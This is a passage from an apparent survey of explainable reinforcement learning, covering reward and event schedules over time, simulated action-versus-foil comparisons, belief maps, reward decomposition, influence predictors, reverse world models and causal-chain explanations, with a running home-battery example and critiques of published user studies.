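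In off-policy learning, an agent trains on another policy's data. Its estimates can grow without limit if it also learns them from other estimates and uses a neural network or similar approximation. De Asis and colleagues call this combination the deadly triad. Their method prevents this growth because no estimate depends on itself. Horizon 1 learns from actual rewards and horizon 2 learns from horizon 1, so an error in one estimate can't feed back into it. This argument assumes that the horizons don't share network weights.

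A stable estimate can still be wrong. If the data contain only a few days on which the agent waited, the explainer has little to learn from, and its errors are larger.

### The taxi that is short of fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues demonstrate the method on a taxi in a small grid. The agent has to collect and deliver a passenger with limited fuel. The explainer predicts events over the next 30 steps, such as the collection and the delivery.

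With 10 units of fuel, the predictions show the taxi picking up the passenger at about steps 4 to 5 and dropping them off at about steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, the taxi refuels first, and the pickup starts to appear in the predictions only from about step 18.

A passenger who saw the taxi drive away from her with 9 units of fuel would probably think it had made a mistake. From the predictions, she can see that it will refuel and then collect her, and roughly how long she has to wait. The predicted collection is about 13 steps later with 9 units than with 10, presumably because 10 are just enough for the trip.

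The same example shows why the horizon matters. If the explainer had looked only 15 steps ahead, it would have shown no collection in the case with 9 units, and the passenger might have concluded that the taxi had abandoned her.

Ruggeri and colleagues also compare driving south with driving east in the same way. The paper includes no user study, so it is an open question whether passengers or operators would read such curves correctly.

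### Can one trust a single comparison?

The accuracy figures look excellent at first sight, with mean squared errors near 10⁻⁴. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.01, or one percentage point for a probability.

The largest errors, however, reach 0.78 for actions that the agent would not have chosen. Such an error could turn a true probability of 88% into a prediction of 10%. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ allows at most about one error of this size in 6,000 predictions. But a user asks about one particular decision and foil, and the large errors occur on foils.

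Users may also be more likely to ask for an explanation in situations where the data poorly support one. People tend to want explanations when an agent does something unusual, and the data contain few examples of the alternative in unusual situations. This is a reason for caution, though no experiment in the paper tests it.

If a simulator is available, a check takes little computation. The explainer can start from the current state, force the foil, let the agent continue, and count how often the event happens. With 100 rollouts, the standard error of the estimated probability is at most 0.05, easily small enough to reveal an error of 0.78. Without a simulator, the explainer can at least count how often the foil appears in similar states in the training data, and leave out the comparison if it almost never does.

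Towers and colleagues check their method by comparing scores and total Q-values with those of the original agents. These checks would not detect a reward assigned to the wrong step, since the total would be nearly the same. The lists for foils may be as unreliable as those of Ruggeri and colleagues, because a trained agent rarely takes those actions either.

### Using a simulator from the start

With a good simulator, you may not need to train anything. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which language models choose an explanation tool to suit the user's question. One tool simulates what follows a given action and records the reward at each step, and can also split the rewards by kind. They tested the system on a controller for four connected water tanks.

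Kim and colleagues prefer simulation because it does not require retraining the agent, as they say both decomposition methods do. This objection applies to Temporal Reward Decomposition but less well to Temporal Policy Decomposition, which leaves the policy unchanged and trains an additional predictor for it. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that many real applications have no simulator.

Their approach follows earlier work that generates the most probable future, which is not the same as the average one. For the battery, the most probable continuation after waiting ends in a bill of £2.00. This would overstate the average bill by 25p and leave out the one day in five when waiting is cheaper. If outcomes depend much on chance, the explainer should simulate many continuations and average them step by step.

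### How far ahead to look

A schedule that stops too early can leave out the reason for the action. If the battery agent's list had only three entries before the remainder, the values for waiting would be 0, 0, 0 and then −1.68 for "later". Every reason to fill the battery would be in the "later" entry, which has no date.

There is a simple upper limit on how much a schedule can miss. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, the discounted rewards after the first H steps add up to at most:

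γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ)

Ruggeri and colleagues give this bound for outcomes between −1 and 1. De Asis and colleagues give the general form, which multiplies the bound by the largest possible reward. You can choose a horizon by deciding how much you are willing to miss and increasing H until the bound falls below that amount. At γ = 0.99 the bound starts at 100, so getting it below 0.1 requires 0.99ᴴ to be less than 0.001, which takes 688 steps.

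| Discount factor γ | Steps needed for a remainder below 0.1 | Largest possible remainder after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 44 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 104 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 66.9 |
| 0.999 | 9,206 | 960.8 |

The Atari agents used γ = 0.99 and predicted 40 steps, so under the bound, up to two thirds of the largest possible return could arrive after the last dated entry. To cover 688 steps with 40 entries, each entry would have to group 18 steps, three times the largest group that Towers and colleagues tried. For Temporal Policy Decomposition, computation grows in proportion to the horizon, because each step of experience updates the predictions for every horizon.

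De Asis and colleagues describe a way to reduce computation by learning only every n-th horizon. For 100 steps with n = 10, this takes 19 operations per step of experience instead of 100. But the explainer then knows only which block of ten steps a reward falls into, so finding the exact step requires learning every horizon.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the agent could receive the largest reward at every step forever. Many tasks are far from that. In the battery example, nothing counts after hour 4, so five entries cover everything even though γ is 0.99. With Temporal Reward Decomposition, one can check whether the list is long enough for a particular decision by comparing the remainders of the action and the foil. If these differ by much less than the Q-values do, the dated entries contain most of the reason for the decision. For the battery with three entries, the remainders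 differ by 1.68 and the Q-values by only 0.68, so the list is too short.

The bound also can't be used to choose a horizon for event predictions, because they don't use discounting. Their horizon has to depend on the question. A passenger who wants to know when the taxi will arrive needs a horizon long enough to include the arrival, even if the arrival adds little to the agent's discounted return.

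### What the dates leave unexplained

Each entry is an average for one step and does not show how the steps are connected. If a list shows an expected reward of 0.2 at each of five steps, the agent may be certain to score once, at an unknown step, or it may have five separate 20% chances and so a one-in-three risk of scoring nothing. The fourth reward in the Space Invaders scene, spread over steps 30 to 40, could be either. A user who has to plan around the result would want to know which.

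Schedules of rewards are also less informative when rewards are rare. Towers acknowledges that his method has trouble with such tasks, because nearly every entry is zero, and expects that adding entries would bring more noise. If a chess program is rewarded only for winning, its list has zeros for the next 40 moves, followed by a remainder that covers the result. Predicting events can help, provided someone knows in advance which events to predict.

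Towers notes that people need some knowledge of reinforcement learning to interpret the charts, so he later had a language model summarise them. A householder would find "about £1.75 this evening" easier to understand than a bar chart of discounted rewards.

Even in plain words, the schedule shows only that filling costs £1.00 now and that waiting costs about £1.75 at hour 4. To decide whether to override the agent, she also needs to know that the evening tariff is usually higher, that the house will need 5 kWh, and that the charge in the battery saves her from buying that energy. Predictions about the state of the world can supply some of these facts, and researchers have pursued them more often than predictions about rewards. Among the methods that explain an action by its expected outcomes, Saulières counts 16 works that describe future states and 10 that describe future rewards.

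## Finding out what the agent expects to happen

An explainer can simulate what follows each action to find out what evening price and demand the battery agent's Q-values are based on. Another option is to train an extra model alongside the agent to record the information that Q-values leave out.

### Simulating the action and the foil

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) simulate the agent's policy and an alternative built from the user's question, and report how the results differ. The simulation requires a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action. If no model is available, a separate program can learn one from experience.

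Their example is an agent that crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it meets a wall and then up. Since this foil covers many steps, changing a single action would not answer the question. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore build a whole foil policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions that the user named:

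foil value(s, a) = Q(s, a) + bonus(s, a)

The bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the current state, and the agent gradually returns to its own policy. The result shows what would happen if the agent followed the user's suggestion for a while.

The printed formula for the bonus can fail, because it depends on how much more immediate reward the foil brings than the agent's action. It works if the householder asks why the agent did not wait. Waiting brings £1.00 more at once, so the bonus is about 1.00, enough to overcome the Q-value gap of 0.68. But suppose she asks the agent with γ at 0.80, which waits, why it did not fill the battery. Filling brings £1.00 less at once, so the bonus is negative and the "foil" policy also waits. An explainer should check that the foil policy takes the foil. Here a bonus just above the Q-value gap of 0.28 would be enough to make it fill the battery.

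The program then simulates both policies for the same number of steps. Classifiers translate the states into concepts the user knows, such as being next to the monster, and the explanation lists the outcomes that occur under only one of the policies. For the battery, the list for waiting would include buying 5 kWh at the high price.

It is unclear whether leaving out the shared outcomes helps people. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports that participants in a user study often preferred complete explanations, which never did worse than contrastive ones, at least when they were of reasonable size. In a pilot by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 participants compared pairs of example explanations and tended to favour those that covered the agent's strategy and gave ample information. The pilot measured only preference, and the best single move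 was usually obvious, so explanations of it may have seemed trivial. The householder's two options fit into two lines, so there is little reason to shorten them.

### Why one likely future is not enough

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable next state at each step. In the battery example, this leaves out the evenings when electricity is cheap. In a longer simulation, even the most probable path can be unlikely. If the most likely event at each step has a probability of 0.8, the chance of it happening ten times in a row is about 11%.

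Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, show the user three scenarios from the current state: the best case, the worst case and the most probable case. The agent follows its own policy in all three, and the scenarios differ only in how the environment responds to its actions. Finding the exact scenarios is computationally hard, so they approximate the best and worst cases by treating the environment as a second agent, which receives the state and the first agent's action and picks one of the possible outcomes. They train one version of this second agent to help the first and another to harm it.

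Comparing an action with a foil only requires a simulator that can predict the next state after any action. To train a helpful or hostile environment, the training program must also be able to set the simulator's random outcomes instead of leaving them to chance.

One of their tests uses a frozen lake, a grid of ice with holes in it. Each move has a one-in-three chance of going in the chosen direction and a one-in-three chance of slipping to each side. They compared each best-case and worst-case scenario with 10,000 random ones from the same start. On a 4 × 4 grid, no random scenario was more extreme than these. On an 8 × 8 grid, the best-case scenarios did at least as well as 82% of the random ones on average, and the worst-case scenarios did at least as badly as 83%. The weaker results came from starting positions that the agent had rarely reached in training. The most probable scenario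 is uninformative on this lake, because any sequence of five moves and slips has a probability of 1 in 243. The paper does not include a user study.

A worst case shown without its probability can also frighten a user needlessly. In another of their tests, wind has a 0.1 probability of pushing drones to the left at each step. A crash that required six of these pushes in a row would happen once in a million attempts. Counts from ordinary rollouts can supply the probability.

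### When the outcome goes against the agent

For the battery, the three scenarios after filling would look identical, because the household pays £1.00 whatever the evening price turns out to be. The possible loss appears only when we compare filling with waiting on the same evening:

| Evening price | Probability | Cost after filling | Cost after waiting | Result of filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
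| £0.40 per kWh | 0.8 | £1.00 | £2.00 | Saves £1.00 |
| £0.15 per kWh | 0.2 | £1.00 | £0.75 | Loses £0.25 |

The explanation has to include the second row, for instance by adding "On about one day in five, the evening price will be low and you will have paid 25p more than you needed to." The chance of at least one such day in the first five is 67%. If she has heard only about the £1.00 saving, she may reasonably conclude that the agent is faulty when it happens.

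Knowing the probability also helps her notice when the forecast really is wrong. Suppose ten of the first 20 evenings are cheap. If the true probability were 0.2 and the evenings were independent, ten or more would be cheap only about 0.3% of the time. She would then have good reason to ask for retraining.

Comparing the two actions under the same evening price matters even more if both costs depend on that price. Suppose the agent could half-fill the battery for £0.50 and buy the other 2.5 kWh in the evening. The total would be £1.50 on an expensive evening and about £0.88 on a cheap one. Compared with waiting, half-filling therefore saves 50p on an expensive evening and loses about 13p on a cheap one. If the explainer simulated each action separately, one run might combine half-filling on an expensive evening with waiting on a cheap one. Half-filling would then appear to lose 75p, although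 it can never lose more than about 13p.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in training agents. It uses counterfactual world models, which take what happened and predict how it would have differed under another action with the same random events. During training, these predictions are used to separate the effect of an action from luck. The paper shows that such a model can be easier to learn than an ordinary world model when the environment is harder to predict than the effect of the action. Although the method is not presented as a way to explain decisions, it would suit an end-of-day report: "Tonight electricity was cheap, so waiting would have saved you 25p."

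Such a report requires a model that forecasts well and, as the survey *World Models* (2026) points out, also reconstructs the hidden causes of what it observed. That is easy with a published price, but it would be much harder if the evening's cost depended on something nobody had recorded, such as how many people were at home.

### A map of expected visits

A simulator's results depend on its own model of the world, and the agent may have learned something different. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, record what the agent has learned in a belief map. For each action in each state, the map gives the expected number of later visits to every combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. They update it together with the Q-values:

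H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

H(s, a) is the map for taking action a in state s, and 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros elsewhere. The action a* is the one with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The update for H is the Q-learning rule with a record of visits in place of the reward. The Q-value is the sum of the map's entries, each multiplied by the reward received there.

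For waiting at hour 0 with γ = 0.99, the entries that affect the Q-value are these:

| Situation at hour 4 | Expected discounted visits | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty battery, high price | 0.768 | −2.00 | −1.54 |
| Empty battery, low price | 0.192 | −0.75 | −0.14 |
| Sum | | | −1.68 |

The table shows the two evenings behind the earlier value of −1.68. To produce it, the designer must make the evening price part of the state, because the map cannot separate situations that the state does not distinguish. Yau and colleagues did something similar for blackjack, adding separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. The entry of 0.768 is the probability of 0.8 after discounting, so the explainer should convert it back before showing it.

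Belief maps are especially useful when the agent is wrong. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it did so because it overestimated the chance of going bust. Similarly, just after the tariff change cut the probability of a high price to 0.1, the battery agent's map would still imply 0.8. A simulator with the new tariff would give 0.1, and the difference would reveal that the agent was filling the battery by mistake.

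Yau and colleagues also prove that one cannot recover a map from the final Q-values, because two different routes can have the same Q-value. They conclude that no method applied after training can produce explanations of this kind. This conclusion is too broad, because one can simulate a trained policy without changing how it was trained.

Subtracting the foil's map from the action's map shows where the two futures differ. For a taxi in a small grid, this revealed two equally good routes. But the maps grow quickly. This taxi task has 500 states and six actions, so a complete table needs 9 million entries (3,000 × 3,000). The guarantee that the map matches the Q-values also applies only to tables, not to neural networks. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a few familiar concepts instead of every state, so that an explanation of a chess move could include the pinned knight it will lead to.

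### Splitting the value by kind of reward

A designer who already knows which costs and benefits matter can use a shorter summary. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the agent learn a separate Q-value for each kind of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + …

The difference between the action and the foil for kind i is then:

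Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, action) − Qᵢ(s, foil)

Gajcin and Dusparic classify this as contrasting objectives, and the simulations of van der Waa and colleagues as contrasting outcomes.

In the battery example, the charging cost contributes −1.00 to the difference and the evening bill +1.68. These match the entries from splitting the Q-value by time, because each cost falls in a single hour. Suppose the designer also included a penalty for battery wear and a reward for having power in reserve, which contribute −0.10 and +0.20. The agent's choice now has four reasons, and a larger system could have dozens.

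To shorten the list, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages add up to 1.10, and the advantage of a lower evening bill alone exceeds that. The researchers then add the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why these advantages are needed, which here is the charging cost. The explanation becomes "The lower evening bill outweighs the cost of charging." It is short and correct, but it still relies on an average, so it again leaves out the cheap evenings.

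The values can also mislead if the training rule is wrong. One earlier rule calculates the value for each kind of reward as if, after the present step, the agent will do whatever is best for that reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent this way in a grid with gold and treasure. Standing directly below the treasure, it kept walking into a wall. Its value for gold was calculated as if it would go on to collect the gold, and its value for treasure as if it would take the treasure, so staying in the game seemed to earn both. Juozapaitis and colleagues' own rule evaluates every kind of reward under the one action that is best overall, and they prove that it converges to the correct values for agents that store their values in tables.

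Another learning rule includes in its predictions the random actions that an agent takes while exploring. Anderson and colleagues used an agent trained this way in their study comparing reward bars with saliency maps. The bars showed large expected penalties for damaging friendly units, although after training the agent apparently never attacked them unless it had no other option. Eight of the 124 participants noticed the discrepancy, and all eight had seen the bars.

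Anderson and colleagues scored each participant's description of how the agent made decisions. People who saw both bars and maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), but people who saw only bars or only maps did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw bars scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012).

The benefit did not reliably extend to predicting the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the fewest correct predictions and the group with neither made the most. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. Some participants tried to take everything into account and lost track of what mattered. A householder with two bars would have less trouble, but the results are still a good reason not to show her every method at once.

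Splitting the reward does not necessarily make the agent perform worse. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* compared an agent with separate values to an ordinary agent on a simulated highway and found that they earned rewards in the same range. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic methods, which learn both a policy and a value estimate.

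### Measuring the influence of rewards and dangers

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues leave the agent as it is and train separate models, called influence predictors, on its experience. Each predictor learns about one source of reward or penalty:

U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′)

The bars around the reward r remove its sign, so strong penalties and strong rewards both give high values. When a user proposes another action, the program simulates the agent's path and the user's path, compares the average influence of each source along the two paths, and turns the result into a sentence. For example, it might explain that going down leads past dangerous blue objects and that going up feels safer.

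The formula takes the maximum for each source separately, like the rule that left the other agent walking into a wall. A predictor for a danger is therefore calculated as if the agent will head for that danger from the next step on. Its value shows how close the danger is, not how likely the agent is to run into it.

Predictors can also miss delayed benefits if their discount factor is too low. In the grid experiment, the agent used γ = 0.99 but the predictors used 0.5. At 0.5, a bill four steps away counts for only 6% of its size, so a predictor with this setting would almost ignore the householder's evening bill.

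Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the explanations on 81 people. Participants predicted whether an agent in a grid would go up or down, saw the answer with an explanation, and then made two more predictions:

| Explanation | Participants with both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Influence-based sentence | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Q-values | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map of values | 12 of 19 (63%) |
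| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Only the difference between the influence-based sentence and no explanation was statistically significant. The sentences also had an advantage in this task because they named the dangerous objects, which was what participants needed to know. Participants rated the sentences easier to understand than the Q-values or the heat map.

To check how faithfully the predictors reflect the agent's decisions, Alabdulkarim and colleagues used them together to choose actions in the grid. The chosen action matched the agent's 72% of the time, and 83% of the time when at least one influence was above a set threshold. An explainer should therefore confirm that the predictors lead to the agent's action in a given state before citing them as the reason for that action.

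### What would have made the agent choose the foil?

A user may care more about how to get the agent to choose the foil than about the foil's consequences. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) add a reverse world model to an agent that has a world model, a learned model of how its surroundings change. The reverse model starts from the state that the user's preferred action would have led to and generates a picture of the state that should have come before it. The researchers train it on the agent's recorded experience in reverse order.

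If the battery agent also received the current price as an input, an answer of this kind might be that the agent would have waited if the price had been above about 34p per kWh. Like the 34p rule, this answer leaves out what happens in the evening.

Singh and colleagues tested the pictures on 70 people. Participants watched an agent in a game-like world fail to make coffee, or make it inefficiently, because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. They had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw what the agent had expected at each snapshot. These 37 identified the change in 64.86% of cases, compared with 26.52% for the other 33, and both groups took about the same time.

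This is a large difference, but the task favored the method. The researchers had deliberately trained each agent in a world that never changed, so the generated pictures resembled the original layout and participants could look for what had changed. The comparison group received no other explanation in place of the pictures. The study therefore supports using reverse models to find out why an agent fails in changed surroundings. It did not test whether these models help people understand a sound decision whose benefit comes later, or whether people can use the pictures to change what the agent does.

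The reverse model also learns which states came before others, but it does not check what the agent would do in them. Before showing a picture to a user, the explainer should confirm that the agent chooses the foil in the generated state.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on what the explainer can change and what the user wants to know. If the agent is already trained and a good simulator is available, the simplest option is to run paired simulations of the action and the foil, which can show losses as well as gains. The other methods need access to training or to the agent's recorded experience.

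| Method | What it requires | What it shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating action and foil | A transition model, a foil policy and a translation into familiar concepts | Outcomes that follow one choice but not the other | A single likely path hides bad luck; an inaccurate model gives wrong outcomes |
| Best, worst and most probable scenarios | A simulator with controllable random outcomes, and extra training | The range of futures under the agent's policy | Omits the foil and the probability of each extreme; less accurate in rarely visited states |
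| Belief map | Extra learning during training, and a small set of states or concepts | Which situations the agent has learned to expect | Becomes too large; loses its guarantee with neural networks |
| Reward split by kind | Separate reward signals during training | Which costs and benefits favour each action | Averages hide losses; some training rules give misleading values |
| Influence predictors | Access to the agent's training experience, and a simulator | Which rewards and dangers lie near each path | Can mention dangers the agent would avoid; a low discount factor hides distant benefits |
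| Reverse world model | Recorded experience, and an agent with a world model | What would have had to be different for the agent to choose the foil | Can generate a state in which the agent would still not choose the foil; omits the later benefit |

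## Showing how the action makes the later benefit possible

In a simulation where the agent fills the battery, the house runs on 5 kWh of stored electricity at hour 4 and buys nothing. This forecast is correct, but it doesn't explain the decision. Suppose the house also had solar panels that would fill the battery by hour 4 anyway. The forecast would be the same, but the agent would have wasted £1.00. The evening saving is a reason to fill the battery now only if the battery would otherwise be empty.

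Simulating the foil as well reveals the difference, because waiting also leads to a full battery in the house with panels. But comparing the two outcomes still does not show how the action leads to the saving, which the householder needs to know to see what could prevent it. Once she knows that the saving comes from using the stored electricity at hour 4, she can work out that she will lose the saving if an electrician disconnects the battery at hour 3 or the family goes out.

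### Opportunity chains

An opportunity chain is a causal chain in which one event enables a second, which causes a third. The psychologist Denis Hilton and colleagues described it in 2005 as one of five types of causal chain. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* brought the idea to reinforcement learning. In its example, someone slips on ice and has an accident. Water from a storm the day before made the ice possible, but the storm alone would not have caused the accident.

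For the battery, the chain has two links:

- Filling the battery at hour 0 enables the house to use 5 kWh of stored electricity at hour 4.
- Using the stored electricity saves the house from buying 5 kWh at the evening price, which is £0.40 per kWh on four days out of five.

The first link is certain because a full battery can always supply the house in this example. The second depends on the family being at home, and the saving exceeds the £1.00 already spent only if the evening price is high. An explanation that combines the two links, such as "Filling the battery saves you money", doesn't show where the decision could go wrong.

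Psychologists use "distal" for a remote cause in the past. In work on reinforcement learning, a distal action is one the agent will take later that depends on its present action. Explaining the agent's choice therefore means following the chain of events forward from that choice, rather than backward as when explaining an accident.

### Action influence models

To produce such chains automatically, a program needs a record of what affects what. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses an action influence model, a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that it affects. Each arrow is labeled with an action, because the effect occurs only when the agent takes that action.

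The main example is StarCraft II, where a player builds supply depots and barracks, trains soldiers called marines, and attacks the enemy. People draw a graph by hand, with arrows showing which quantities affect others. The numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of friendly units only when the agent trains marines, so those arrows are labeled "train marines". The program then uses the agent's recorded experience to learn an equation for how much each action changes each quantity.

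If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot, the program starts from the number of depots and follows the arrows to the quantities that bring reward. Depots lead to friendly units, which lead to destroyed enemy units and buildings. Because chains can be long, the program keeps only the first and last links.

This shortening can remove the connection that the user needs. In one example, the user asks why the agent built a depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and according to the model it would choose barracks if it had three. The number of friendly units is 22 in both cases, so the program leaves it out and reports only what differs, along with the goal. The answer is that building a depot is more desirable because it brings more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. A user who doesn't know the game cannot tell from this how a depot helps the agent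 reach that goal.

Even so, explanations of this kind helped people predict what the agent would do. Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four groups of 30 and asked each person to make eight predictions. A correct prediction earned two points, and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
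| State-action | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The group given causal explanations scored significantly higher than the group given state-action explanations (p = 0.034) and the group given none (p = 0.006). The more detailed causal explanations were not significantly better than no explanation, so extra detail in the graph brought no clear benefit. None of the explanations significantly affected trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before their trust changes, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player.

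### Adding the action that becomes possible

The distal explanation model builds on the same graph and adds the later action that the current action makes possible. It works in four steps. Suppose the agent trains a marine, and the user asks why it did not build barracks.

The program looks up the chain for training marines in the causal graph. The chain runs from friendly units to destroyed enemy units and buildings, and "attack" is the later action in the chain.

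The equations in an action influence model describe the game rather than the agent's choices, so the new model uses a surrogate decision tree to find the reasons for an action. The tree has no more end points than the agent has actions, which keeps the list of reasons short. The program collects the conditions that lead to the agent's action and drops any about quantities outside the causal chain. To answer a "why not" question, it slightly changes the values in those conditions until the tree's output is the alternative action (the foil), then compares the new values with the real ones. Here the relevant quantity is the number of friendly units.

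A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, receives the agent's recent states and actions. It predicts the next action that belongs to the chain, in this case "attack". The program uses this prediction only if that action is also on the graph's chain for the agent's current action.

The program puts the parts into a fixed sentence template. In the StarCraft example, the sentence describes the number of friendly units as below "the optimal number 18", presents training a marine as the way to enable an attack, and ends with the goal of destroying units and buildings.

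The method can't fully support this sentence. The threshold in the tree is where the surrogate switches to another action, and nothing shows that it is the best army size. The number 18 is also unexplained, because the text introducing the example gives 10 as the actual number of units and 5 as the contrasting one. The word "enable" is doubtful, since an agent with ten units can presumably attack already, and another marine would only make the attack stronger. The word is accurate in the battery example, because an empty battery cannot supply the house at all.

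The network also does not test whether one action depends on another. It learns which action tends to come next, and an action can regularly follow another without needing it. The claim that one action enables the other therefore depends on the graph.

Another restriction of the model is that its network predicts only the agent's own actions. In the battery example, the house draws on the battery automatically, and after hour 0 the agent can only wait. The explanation would therefore never include the evening use, which is the middle of the opportunity chain. To include it, the designer would have to make discharging the battery a separate action or extend the network to predict events.

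The tree must also choose the same action as the agent. It did so 97% of the time in StarCraft, but only 73% of the time for an agent landing a spacecraft and 68% for one controlling a walking robot. When they differ, the tree's conditions explain an action the agent did not take. The paper gives no comparable figure for the recurrent network, so we don't know how often the "enables" part of the sentence names the right action.

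### Did the explanations help?

The researchers tested the model on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds an army and destroys an enemy base. In the rescue scenario, it finds a missing unit and flies it home. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant work on separate parts of a map to construct the series of buildings they need to produce an elite unit.

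Every participant completed all three scenarios, with a different type of explanation in each, so 30 people saw each combination. They watched clips, asked "why" and "why not" questions, and then made four predictions. In the first two scenarios they predicted the agent's next action, while in the collaborative scenario they chose what they would do next to help it.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
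|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.53 or 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Rescue | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Collaborative | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The figures are proportions of correct answers. Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios. They did significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario (p < 0.001, versus 0.297 and 0.095 in the other two).

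The paper's table gives two values for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, 0.53 in the comparison with no explanation and 0.50 in the comparison with distal explanations. The 0.50 is probably a misprint. With 120 answers in each condition, the test statistic reported for distal against causal explanations, 1.085, fits a proportion of 0.53 and would be more than twice as large at 0.50. The difference between distal and causal explanations is not significant with either value.

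Participants' ratings followed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, about 40% gave distal explanations the top mark for being complete, sufficient, satisfying and understandable, compared with about 20% for causal ones. In the other scenarios, the only significant difference among eight comparisons was in the ratings for sufficient detail in the adversarial scenario.

The study did not isolate the effect of the "enables" clause on the large difference in the collaborative scenario. The causal explanation for training a marine mentions getting more friendly units and the goal. The distal explanation keeps the goal but replaces getting more friendly units with the attack that the marine enables, and it adds the current number of units and a threshold for that number. These numbers come from the decision tree, which the causal explanation doesn't use. The clause, the numbers, or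 both could have helped.

The test may also have favoured the distal explanations, because they name an action the agent will take later, and participants had to say what the agent would do next or how to support it. Someone could do well by remembering that action without understanding why it depended on the earlier one. A fairer comparison would add a group whose explanations contain the same numbers and name the later action but leave out its dependence on the earlier one.

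The paper does not settle why the benefit was so much larger in the collaborative scenario, but it mentions that people may have common-sense knowledge of rescues and battles. That knowledge could let them predict an army's attack without an explanation, while the order of construction in an unfamiliar game is hard to guess. If this is the reason, an "enables" clause is most useful when the user doesn't know the rules that connect the steps. A householder who has owned a battery for years, for example, would then gain little from hearing that it can supply the house later.

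### Learning the causal graph from data

The researchers drew the graphs for all of these scenarios by hand, which they name as a weakness of their model. A battery's graph needs only four arrows, but a large system may have hundreds of quantities, and the program will write a sentence from any arrow, even a wrong one.

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from the agent's experience. For each pair of quantities, a statistical test checks whether the present value of one helps predict the next value of the other, given all the other present values. If it does, the program draws an arrow from the first to the second. For example, if the bill at hour 4 varies with the battery's charge and nothing else accounts for this, the program draws an arrow from charge to bill.

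A neural network then estimates how strongly each arrow applies under a given action, and the program drops the weak arrows. To explain a decision, the program simulates the most likely continuation, copies the graph once for each step, and marks every path that leads from the action to a reward. Like other methods that follow a single likely future, this one leaves out less likely outcomes, such as the cheap evenings.

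One agent plays a small StarCraft II task in which it has 15 minutes to train as many marines as possible. The method learned an opportunity chain that nobody had drawn beforehand. It shows that the agent builds supply depots because barracks require at least one and because the number of depots limits the number of marines. In a separate artificial test with misleading correlations, the method identified the true dependencies with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% without the statistical tests. In the StarCraft task, leaving out the tests produced false claims, such as that depots multiply by themselves as time passes.

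The learned StarCraft graph also has no arrow from workers to money. More workers do collect more money in the game, but the agent had tried too rarely to build more of them for the graph to include this effect. The battery agent would have the same problem if it had filled the battery every day. The charge at hour 4 would never vary, so no test could detect its effect on the bill, and the chain would lack its most important link.

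A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that something doesn't matter. Yu and colleagues tested an agent that lands a spacecraft, and their program found no causes for the craft coming to rest. They attribute this to a lack of suitable experience, yet they also conclude that coming to rest was not an important consideration for the agent. That conclusion goes too far, because the lack of experience is enough to explain the missing arrows.

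In the StarCraft task, the agent trained on simulations from the same learned model, so the lack of a link from workers to money may have affected its decisions as well as the explanations. A chain without that link could describe the agent's reasons accurately and still misrepresent the game, in which case a player who noticed the omission would have found a flaw in the agent.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) present a newer method that doesn't tie arrows to actions. They object that in games with many units, arrows tied to actions often show obvious effects, such as attacking units damaging the enemy's base, and that the usual statistical tests are slow. The first objection is reasonable for experienced players, but an end user who is new to a system may need the obvious links too.

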